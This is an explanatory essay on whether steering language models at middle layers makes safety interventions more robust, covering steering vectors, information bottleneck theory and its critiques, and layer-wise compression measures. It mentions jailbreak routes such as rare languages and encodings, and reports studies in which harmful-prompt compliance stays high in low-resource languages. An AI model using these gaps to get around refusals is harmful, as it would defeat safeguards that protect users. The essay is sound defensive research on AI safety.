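# Do compressed middle layers make safety interventions on language models more robust?

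## The argument for intervening in the middle layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train these models to behave safely, for instance to refuse requests for help with a crime, but this training can fail on inputs unlike the ones the developers used. Steering can supplement the training. While the model runs, an operator alters some of its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to make a behaviour more or less likely, without changing the trained model itself.

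Most steering methods act at one or a few points in the network, often near the middle. A common argument for the middle is roughly that the network compresses its input on the way in and unpacks an answer on the way out, so the region in between holds the most abstract version of what the text means. On this view, a safety intervention there should generalize better to unfamiliar inputs than one near either end. The argument treats three questions with separate answers as one: whether middle layers compress, whether interventions there are stronger, and whether they generalize better.

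### From tokens to output

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. Because the number of layers varies between models, researchers often give a layer's position as a depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. Layer 48 of GPT-3 is at 50% depth.

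Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a picture of this stack that much steering work now uses. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum that builds up this way is the residual stream, and its value for one token after layer ℓ is that token's hidden state at ℓ. Leaving out some rescaling:

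hℓ = token vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The residual stream is a sum, so anything a layer or an operator adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector added after layer 13 is part of the input to layer 14 and remains available to the layers above it, while the layers below have already processed that token. The upper layers may amplify the vector, turn it into words or cancel it, which is a large part of why the depth of an intervention could matter.

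An operator can intervene in a language model in four places. They can change the prompt, for example by putting an instruction before the user's text. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. This changes the weights, the fixed numbers that define what each layer computes, and the change stays with the model. They can edit the output probabilities, for example by setting some to zero. Finally, they can steer the model by changing a layer's activations, between the prompt and the output, but the effect lasts only as long as they keep applying it. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for such methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) treat prompting and fine-tuning as the established tools and list their weaknesses. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and further training can undo them, they depend on the quality of the data, and it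 is hard to see what they changed inside the model.

### Steering vectors and probes

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give a simple recipe. They take a multiple-choice question and append either the answer letter that displays a behaviour or the letter that displays its opposite. They run the model on both versions, record the hidden state at the answer letter after layer ℓ, subtract one from the other, and average over all N pairs:

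vℓ = (1/N) · Σ [ hℓ(positive version) − hℓ(negative version) ]

The result is the steering vector. While the model answers some new prompt, they add a multiple of it to the hidden state of every token after that prompt:

new hℓ = hℓ + α · vℓ

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

Hidden states in the smaller of the two chat models have 4,096 coordinates, but this example uses three to show the arithmetic, with refusal as the behaviour. One pair gives (2, 1, 5) for the refusing version and (0, 1, 4) for the complying one, a difference of (2, 0, 1). Another pair gives (3, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 1), a difference of (2, 2, −1). The mean difference is v = (2, 1, 0). The last coordinate is higher for refusal in one pair and lower in the other, so it cancels. Averaging over many pairs is meant to remove such inconsistent differences. Anything that differs the same way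 in every pair remains, so if all the refusing examples were also longer, v would partly represent length. Steering adds αv to the hidden state of a new prompt, so (0, 3, 2) becomes (2, 4, 2) with α = 1 and (−2, 2, 2) with α = −1.

A probe reads hidden states without changing them. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to tell from a hidden state whether some property is present. The vector v can serve as a probe if we multiply it with a hidden state coordinate by coordinate and add up the products to get a score. The two refusing examples score 5 and 10 and the complying ones 1 and 4, so a cut-off at 4.5 separates the two groups. The new prompt scores 3, on the complying side, and 8 after steering with α = 1.

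Probing leaves the model's answer unchanged, whereas steering changes the computation that produces it, so Wu and colleagues evaluate detection and steering separately. They check detection scores against labels and have another language model grade the steered text. A direction can work well for detection but poorly for steering, because a hidden state may encode a property that the later layers don't use.

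In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) added vectors at the middle layer of three small models and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. On two of their three reasoning tasks, the change grew with roughly the square of α, the factor that scales the vectors, whether α was positive or negative. They used the middle layer because earlier work had found that intervening there was sufficient.

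### What "robust" can mean

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to develop an intervention and the inputs it is applied to later. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) are concerned with shifts between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand. They note that jailbreaks alone can use rare languages, encodings, ASCII art or images.

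To call a steering vector robust under such a shift can mean any of the following:

- Its effect carries over. A vector that produces refusals on the inputs it came from also produces them on new ones.
- Its effect does not reverse. There is no group of inputs on which adding the refusal vector makes the model comply more.
- It spares other abilities. The model still writes fluently, knows what it knew and helps with harmless requests.

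Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, as the Llama 2 experiments illustrate. Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on 50 held-out questions in the original multiple-choice format and then on open-ended questions, a real but modest shift. The vectors' effects carried over to the open-ended questions. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the effects of fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice data did not carry over.

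The direction of the effect was less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of human correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Averages can also hide reversals, because a vector that raises a behaviour on forty prompts and lowers it on ten will usually still raise the average.

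The vectors made little difference to scores on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, but larger values of α degraded the text. Wu and colleagues account for such degradation by grading each output from 0 to 2 separately for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Their score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

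### The chain of premises

"Compression" is used here in its information-theoretic sense. The mutual information between two variables, written I(X;T), is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely prompts: a harmful request and a harmless one, each in English and in French translation. Identifying the prompt, X, takes two bits. If an internal variable T records only whether the request is harmful, I(X;T) is one bit, because T leaves out the language. If the model's refusals depend on T, anyone who can push T toward "harmful" can make the model refuse in both languages, without having seen a French prompt. In information bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps what predicts the target and drops the rest, which is a reason to expect networks to learn variables like T.

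Casper and colleagues argue that a model's input space is vast compared with the set of features that matter for its task, and that the model forms "compressed, abstract, and structured" representations as it processes the input. They therefore train the model while an adversary perturbs its hidden states instead of its input, hoping to reach failures for which they have no examples. They searched for the best layer and settled on relatively early ones in transformers (layer 3 of 24 in one text classifier), so their work supports intervening inside the network more than it supports intervening at the exact middle. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the method as targeting intermediate layers because abstract features reside there.

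Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LASA* that safety training is tied to the languages of its training data, while the model's understanding of meaning extends across languages. They say developers should therefore base safety on the intermediate layer where meaning dominates. Their method trains a small network to detect harmfulness from that layer, then trains the model to respond to the network's output. With safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean, the method reduced the success rate of Swahili attacks on one 7-billion-parameter model to 13%, while most standard training methods left it near 50%.

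Spelled out for steering, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Middle layers hold compressed hidden states.
2. The compression discards surface detail, such as the wording, language and format of the prompt.
3. What remains is abstract. It tracks what the text asks for, however the user put it.
4. A change to an abstract variable carries over to all the surface forms that share it.
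5. Steering in the middle layers is therefore more robust than steering elsewhere.

Whether middle layers are compressed has to be measured layer by layer in many models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-depth "compression valley" in models that predict the next token, and explains the usefulness of these layers as a balance between keeping features and discarding noise. That explanation already includes the claim that the middle layers discard surface detail, which needs separate evidence because a compression measure shows how much a layer compresses but not what it discards. Probes trained at every depth to recover the prompt's language or exact wording could provide that evidence. If the language is as easy to recover at 50% depth as at 10%, the compression has not removed it.

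Tests for abstraction use prompts that differ in form but share a meaning, usually translations. Yang and colleagues ran the same queries in several languages and measured whether the hidden states at each layer cluster by query or by language. They used the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clustering by query rises toward the middle layers and then falls, while clustering by language does the opposite. They call the layer where the gap between the two scores is widest the semantic bottleneck.

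Work on individual model components supports the same conclusion. In another study of that model, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), neurons that track the language peak in the final layers, while neurons for the concept are in the early and middle ones. When Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) summarizes half a dozen studies with similar findings and infers that steering in late layers should work best for changing the output language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports a conflicting result, in which English steering vectors worked on non-English output and outperformed vectors from the output language itself. In a fully language-neutral space, the two should have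 done about equally well.

Clusters are only observations. To test whether a change carries over, researchers have to build a vector on one surface form and apply it to others, such as another language or images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) applies refusal directions to models that accept both text and pictures.

The conclusion is comparative, so it needs more evidence. A fair test would steer the same behaviour at early, middle and late layers, adjusting the strength until the effect on familiar inputs is equal. It would then compare how well the effect carries over to unfamiliar inputs, whether it reverses, and what side effects it has. Without the adjustment, steering could seem to generalize better at one layer when it is only stronger there.

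### An English vector on French prompts

Refusal across languages shows the argument's appeal. Suppose an operator has a refusal vector computed from English prompts, and a user writes in German. Near the input, an English request and its German translation have few tokens in common. Near the output, the model is selecting words, and refusals typically open with "I" in English and "Ich" in German, so pushing the model toward the English word may not make it refuse in German. If the model represents "harmful, decline" independently of language somewhere in between, the English vector should work there for German too.

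In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They computed an English refusal vector by subtracting the mean hidden state over 128 harmless prompts from the mean over 128 harmful ones, then added it at a single layer while the model answered 572 harmful prompts in each language. In Google's gemma-2-9b-it, the rate of compliance with harmful prompts fell to 0% for most languages. Vectors computed from German and Thai prompts worked about as well.

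That model had little room to improve in French, since it complied with only 1.9% of the harmful French prompts to begin with. Yoruba was a better test because compliance started at 58%, and it fell to 28%. The refusal directions of different languages were also roughly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B they matched most closely around layer 12 of 32 (38% depth), though the comparison favours that depth because the source direction came from there.

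Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added an English refusal vector to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tested it in three further languages. Harmful compliance dropped from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's hidden states also separated harmful from harmless prompts far less clearly in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian, and the refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik diverged from the English one. Ivanova interprets this as evidence that an English vector has limited effect in languages whose representations align only weakly with English. A defender of the argument can accept this, since changing a shared variable can affect only the languages that share it.

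## What information bottleneck theory says, and what its critics found

The idea that networks generalize because they compress comes from information bottleneck theory. The theory does not predict compressed middle layers, and much of the early evidence for compression in trained networks depended on how researchers measured it.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to shorten a signal while keeping what matters in it. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the recording. It is a good summary for someone who wants the words and a poor one for someone who wants to identify the speaker. They therefore let a second variable, Y, define what matters. Given a signal X, they look for the code T that minimizes

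I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is a penalty equal to the number of bits the code keeps about the signal. I(T;Y) is the number of bits the code gives about Y, and β sets how many bits about the signal are worth keeping to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0 the best code maps every signal to the same point, and as β grows without limit it keeps ever finer detail.

The four equally likely prompts from the earlier example are a harmful and a harmless request, each in English and in French. If Y is whether the request is harmful, a code that copies the whole prompt scores 2 − β, one that keeps only harmfulness scores 1 − β, one that keeps only the language scores 1, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. For any β above 1, the harmfulness code has the lowest, and therefore best, score, which fits the argument for middle layers.

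But the result depends on the choice of Y. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, and the right next token depends on the language of the text. Suppose Y is the first word of a good reply, and this word is different for each of the four prompts. Copying the whole prompt now scores 2 − 2β, which beats 1 − β whenever β is above 1, so the best code keeps the language too. Safety researchers treat language, format and tone as surface detail, but these features help a model predict text.

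### Where the theory expects the least information

A network computes each layer's state from the state before it, without looking at the input again. Let T₁ be the state after one layer and T₂ the state after the next. The information they jointly hold about X splits up in two ways:

I(X; T₁,T₂) = I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂|T₁)

I(X; T₁,T₂) = I(X;T₂) + I(X;T₁|T₂)

The bar means "given", so I(X;T₂|T₁) is what T₂ adds about X for someone who already knows T₁. This is zero, because the network computes T₂ from T₁ alone. The last term in the second line cannot be negative. Therefore I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁), which is the data processing inequality. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it out for a stack of k layers with output Ŷ:

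H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Tₖ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

H(X) is the entropy of the input, the average number of bits needed to identify it. Information about the input can only stay level or fall with depth, so under the theory, compression is greatest at the end of the network. A state at 50% depth cannot be more compressed, in this sense, than one at 90%.

Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, objects that residual connections break this chain because they let information bypass a layer. The objection is correct for what each layer computes on its own. But a transformer's hidden state is that computation added to the layer's input, so it includes whatever bypassed the layer and depends only on the previous hidden state. The inequality therefore still holds for hidden states, provided T covers those of all tokens together.

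A single token's state can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other tokens. For example, suppose a prompt has two tokens, each of which is one of two equally likely words, so the prompt carries two bits. Before the first layer, the second token's state holds one bit, its own word. After attention copies in the first word, that state can hold both bits, but the total across the two states is still two bits, as it was before the first layer.

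Skean and colleagues report a compression valley at mid-depth, measured by matrix-based entropy, which tracks how evenly hidden states spread over directions. This entropy can fall and then rise again in later layers. The mutual information between a prompt and the whole hidden state cannot rise once it has fallen, so the valley must be compression in some other sense.

### The two phases of training

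In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the bottleneck to neural networks and concluded that compression is necessary for generalization. They reasoned that a limited sample is enough to estimate how a simple representation relates to the label, but not how a complex one does.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then looked for compression in 50 small networks, trained from different random starting weights on an artificial problem. The networks learned to label patterns of 12 binary digits, of which there are 4,096, as 0 or 1. They had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

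During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second stretch the compression phase and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. In their account, the adjustments are mostly noise once the error is low, and the resulting random drift in the weights erases any detail about the input that the network does not need to keep its error low. They believed this compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, or merely memorizing their training examples.

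Their own results limit the claim. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase removed information about the label as well. The deeper layers also compressed faster than those near the input, which fits the data processing inequality and does not suggest that the middle layers are special.

### How binning produces compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. In larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used a different estimation method and also found that the tanh layers compressed but the ReLU layers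 did not.

A network with a single hidden unit shows why. It multiplies a random number X by a weight w and applies tanh, and the researcher sorts the output into 30 bins, which can carry at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. While w is small, the outputs stay near zero, and raising w spreads them over more bins. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two outermost bins. The bin then depends only on whether X was positive, which is one bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs land in the zero bin whatever the size of w, but the other half spread over more bins as w grows.

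The tanh unit loses no information, since its exact output determines X. For a continuous input, the mutual information with such a unit is infinite, because the output specifies the input to unlimited decimal places. For N equally likely inputs that all produce different states, it is log₂ N at every layer throughout training, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. The falling curve therefore comes from the bins, which the network does not use. Saxe and colleagues also describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalize identically, yet differ in their measured information about the input.

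The critics also tested the theory's causal claims. Some networks generalized without compressing, and others did the reverse. Training on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, produced about as much compression as small-batch training.

One of the critics' experiments supports part of the theory. They gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and some that did not. During fitting, rather than in a later phase, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant inputs even as their total information about the whole input rose. The argument for middle layers depends more on this selective loss than on a fall in total information.

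### Networks that really lose information

Measured compression is more meaningful when the noise or rounding is part of the network, because later layers then lose the information too. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) studied networks that add noise to their own states. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) reports their finding that compression in these networks comes from clustering. Later layers can reliably distinguish two inputs only if their states are further apart than the noise typically moves them. As training pulls the states of similar inputs together, the inputs become harder to distinguish and the mutual information falls.

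Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose units were rounded to one of 256 values, and calculated the mutual information exactly. On the 12-digit problem, the output layer went through both phases in every experiment. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. On MNIST, a ReLU network with a layer of just two units compressed slightly but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer scored above 95%, and their hidden layers stayed at or near the maximum possible information despite the rounding.

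They also varied the number of bins in the original method. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always satisfies.

Earlier studies disagree about whether networks go through a compression phase. Of the 21 that Lorenzen and colleagues list, following a review by Geiger, six observed one, six did not, and nine had mixed results. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), Geiger considers the absence of compression more likely. In *The learning phases in NN*, Schneider (2022) trained decoders to rebuild images from a layer's activations instead of measuring mutual information. The reconstruction error first fell during training and later rose, which suggests the layer had begun to discard detail. The pattern was clear in the last layer and weaker closer to the input.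 So when compression appears without artificial bins, it is mostly near the output.

### What compression can guarantee

Even if networks need not compress, compression might still help those that do. An earlier conjecture bounded the generalization gap (the error on new examples minus the error on training examples) by a quantity that grows with 2 to the power I(X;T). If I(X;T) is 20 bits, the bound falls below 1 only with more than half a million training examples. The conjecture is also false for networks that learn their representation from the same data, because a network can have low I(X;T) and still memorize its training set.

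Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that covers this case. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it says that with high probability, for each hidden layer ℓ,

generalization gap ≲ √( [ I(X;Tℓ|Y) + I(φℓ;S) ] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, S is the training set, and φℓ is the encoder, the part of the network up to layer ℓ. I(X;Tℓ|Y) is the information the layer holds about the input beyond what the label explains. I(φℓ;S) accounts for memorization by measuring how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalization error, but not a necessary one.

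This bound comes closer than anything else in the theory to supporting interventions at middle layers. Information about the input can only fall with depth, while dependence on the training set can only grow if we measure it through the weights of all layers up to ℓ, so their sum could be smallest somewhere in between. But the bound limits the error of the whole network, so a minimum at layer 12 would not make layer 12 a better place to intervene than layer 30. The bound also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover distribution shift.

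Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, defend the two phases with a different explanation. Neural collapse is the tendency of classifiers, late in training, to draw all training examples of a class toward a single point in the last hidden layer. They rescale that layer's states to a maximum length of 1, add a little noise with standard deviation σ to keep the mutual information finite, and prove that

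I(X;T|Y) ≤ (mean squared distance to the class average) / 2σ²

The bound is in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. With σ = 0.1 and a mean squared distance of 0.02, the layer holds at most one nat beyond the label. If training shrinks the distance to 0.002, the bound drops to 0.1 nats. With σ = 0.01, both bounds would be a hundred times larger, so the numbers still depend on an arbitrary choice of noise.

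The theory also explains why compression can come late. Weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lengthens the time needed for collapse but not the time needed to fit the training data. In the MNIST experiments, stronger weight decay made both the collapse and the drop in superfluous information happen earlier. Some of the mutual information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, but a second measure of statistical dependence showed the same pattern.

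Language models don't collapse this way. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped hidden states near the end of 14 language models by the next token in the text. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was among states with the same next token, and in the other it was 69%. Abrahao argues that this spread stores context the model needs, whereas the usual interpretation is that such models have not finished collapsing. Abrahao also proves, for a binary case, that states must stay spread out wherever context helps to choose between tokens of the same category.

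### Language models keep the whole prompt

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different final hidden states at the last token.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is smooth, and it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero. Random starting weights fall in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length, smooth activation functions and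 exact arithmetic. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets these conditions, but computing the inverse efficiently remains hard.

Real models round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer. They also found none after reducing the precision of the weights to 4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. These distances are absolute, so they do not show how well separated the states are relative to their size.

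They then recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm takes the states of all tokens at one layer and works from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The running time rose only slightly with layer depth.

If the last token's final state identifies the prompt, its mutual information with the prompt is the full H(X). By the data processing inequality, the whole state at every earlier layer must hold that much too. Mutual information is therefore constant across layers, and no layer literally compresses the prompt. The argument's second premise, that middle layers discard the prompt's wording, language and format, is false in the information-theoretic sense.

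Even if the critics are right, prompts with the same meaning may lie close together in the middle layers, or there may be a direction along which harmfulness varies and language does not. These are weaker premises than compression, but either would help a steering vector carry over between languages. Neither requires the model to discard information, because a hidden state can represent whether a prompt is harmful along one direction and still record its language. Mutual information can stay high when prompts lie close together, because it counts a difference in the sixth decimal place in full, even if that difference never affects later layers.

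### When the best code keeps a shortcut

Even where compression occurs, it may discard the wrong information. Suppose a network learns to label requests as harmful or harmless from two yes-or-no features, and half the requests are harmful. One feature is a shortcut, such as the presence of a violent word, and agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data. The other is a slightly noisy measure of the true cause, what the user wants, and agrees 90% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent.

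A feature that agrees with a balanced label with probability p carries this many bits about it:

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

That gives 0.71 bits for the shortcut and 0.53 for the cause. Each takes one bit to store, so the shortcut scores better on the bottleneck objective at every positive β. It also scores better than any other one-bit code, such as one that records whether both features indicate harm, which carries 0.66 bits.

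The inputs then change so that the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, while the cause still agrees 90% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the original classifier and of a new one trained on the same code after the change.

| Code keeps | Bits about the label in training | Accuracy in training | After the change, old classifier | After the change, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
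| Shortcut only | 0.71 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Cause only | 0.53 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 0.83 | 95% | 50% | 90% |

The code with both features does no better at first, because the old classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. But that code still contains the cause, so a new classifier can learn to use it. The shortcut-only code has discarded the cause, and by the data processing inequality no later layer can restore it. More compression therefore leaves the network with fewer ways to recover from this shift.

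The theory cannot prevent this, because its objective depends only on the training distribution. One way to identify the shortcut as unreliable is to add an invariance condition, which requires a feature to relate to the label in the same way across several training environments. If the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time in one data set and 70% in another, while the cause agreed with it 90% of the time in both, the condition would exclude the shortcut.

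Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that a bottleneck can help once such a condition is in place. In linear classification, a model can pass the invariance test and still give some weight to an unreliable feature, as long as that weight never changes an answer in the training data. A large enough shift in the feature will then cause errors. Choosing the lowest-entropy representation among those that pass removes the extra weight. Ahuja and colleagues proved that combining invariance with a bottleneck works if the invariant features contain all the information about the label and the shift stays within certain limits.

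### From predicting labels to changing states

All of these results are about how well a network predicts labels. Steering depends on how the state is encoded and how the later layers respond to changes in it. Mutual information does not determine that response, because it stays the same under any invertible re-encoding of the state. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat this invariance as an advantage, since it lets them compare networks whose individual units encode different things.

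Code A and Code B are two ways to store the four prompts from earlier. Code A has one coordinate for "harmful" and one for "French", each 1 if true and 0 if false. Code B has the same "French" coordinate, but its first coordinate is 1 if exactly one of "harmful" and "French" is true, and 0 otherwise.

| Prompt | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, English | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, English | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
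| Harmless, French | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Harmful, French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both codes hold two bits about the prompt and one bit about harmfulness, so every quantity in the theory is the same for both. Subtracting the harmless English state from the harmful English state also gives the same vector, (1, 0), in both codes. In code A, adding this vector to the state for a harmless French prompt gives the state for a harmful one, as intended. In code B, adding it to the state for a harmful French prompt gives (1, 1), which is the state for a harmless one, so a vector meant to cause refusals would make the model comply.

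Steering can also produce states that no prompt would. In code B, adding the vector to a harmless French prompt gives (2, 1), which is not in the table. I(X;T) is an average over the states that real inputs produce, so it can't predict how later layers will treat (2, 1). That depends on the directions and distances between states, and on how those layers generalize to new states.

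## Measuring compression in the layers of language models

Mutual information does not depend on directions or distances, so researchers studying compression in language models mostly measure the geometry of the hidden states instead. Two of their measures seem to contradict each other, because matrix-based entropy falls in the middle layers of many models while intrinsic dimension rises there.

### Matrix-based entropy

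Take one prompt and one layer, and stack the hidden states of the prompt's tokens into a matrix X with one row per token. The singular values of X, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of the rows as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of all the rows, so each direction j has a share of that total:

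pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Matrix-based entropy is the entropy of these shares:

H(X) = −Σ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ

It is zero when all rows lie along one line and reaches its maximum, log₂ r, when the rows spread evenly over r directions. The table shows three prompts of two tokens each, in a model whose hidden states have two coordinates.

| Prompt | Hidden states | Squared singular values | Shares | Entropy |
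|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% | 1 bit |
| B | (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100 and 1 | 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits |
| C | (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) | 2.02 and 0.02 | 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits |

The states of the two tokens in prompt C point in nearly the same direction, which is what most people would picture as compression. In prompt B the directions differ as much as in prompt A, but one state is ten times as long. Dividing that state by ten turns B back into A, so B has lost no information, yet its entropy is as low as C's. Since rescaling can both lower and restore this entropy, the entropy can recover in later layers, unlike mutual information.

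Skean and colleagues use the measure in two ways. Prompt entropy compares the tokens of one prompt, as above. Dataset entropy compares prompts with each other, using the average hidden state of each prompt as a row. The compression valley is a dip in prompt entropy.

### Better embeddings from the middle layers

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, so that software can search or sort texts by comparing vectors. Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which cover classification, clustering and the reordering of search results. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, a transformer that uses the text on both sides of each word; and Mamba, a non-transformer model that updates a running summary as it processes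 the text. They also tested LLM2Vec models, which other researchers had converted to process text in both directions.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer, often one near 50% depth, beat the final layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, lists some of the smaller gains. The average score rose from 49.8% to 53.3% in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, from 46.9% to 50.9% in a small Mamba model, and from 64.7% to 66.8% in an LLM2Vec model with 8 billion parameters. These comparisons are between the best of all layers and one fixed layer, so part of each gain comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores.

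Pythia has a pronounced valley, which deepens during training and is deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as an information bottleneck that comes from predicting text from left to right. Results from image models support the link to this kind of training. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, has a valley and gives its best features at mid-depth, whereas the features of four image transformers trained in other ways keep improving up to the final layer.

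The connection between the valley and good embeddings is weaker. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is nearly flat, yet their middle layers also give better embeddings than their final ones. Two retrained versions of Llama 3 8B both became less sensitive to typos, though one has higher prompt entropy than the original and the other has lower. Skean and colleagues also mention that the last layer may specialize too much in the model's training task to provide general features. This explanation covers all of these models and doesn't depend on a valley.

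They also measured entropy inside the layers. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts show only mild compression, and the sharp drop in entropy appears once the model adds those outputs to the residual stream. They suggest that the residual stream acts as a noise filter, but the drop could also be caused by something large that builds up in the residual stream and stays there.

### One enormous hidden state

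In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), including two members of Skean's team, trace the valley to a massive activation. This is an extremely large hidden state on one token, usually a marker that opens the text. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, they recorded the length of the first token's hidden state and the prompt entropy at every layer for about 7,500 maths problems. Entropy collapsed at the layer where the first token's state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Each model has the same such layer for every prompt, which is layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

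Layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama 3 8B is an outlier because its first token is already very large in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

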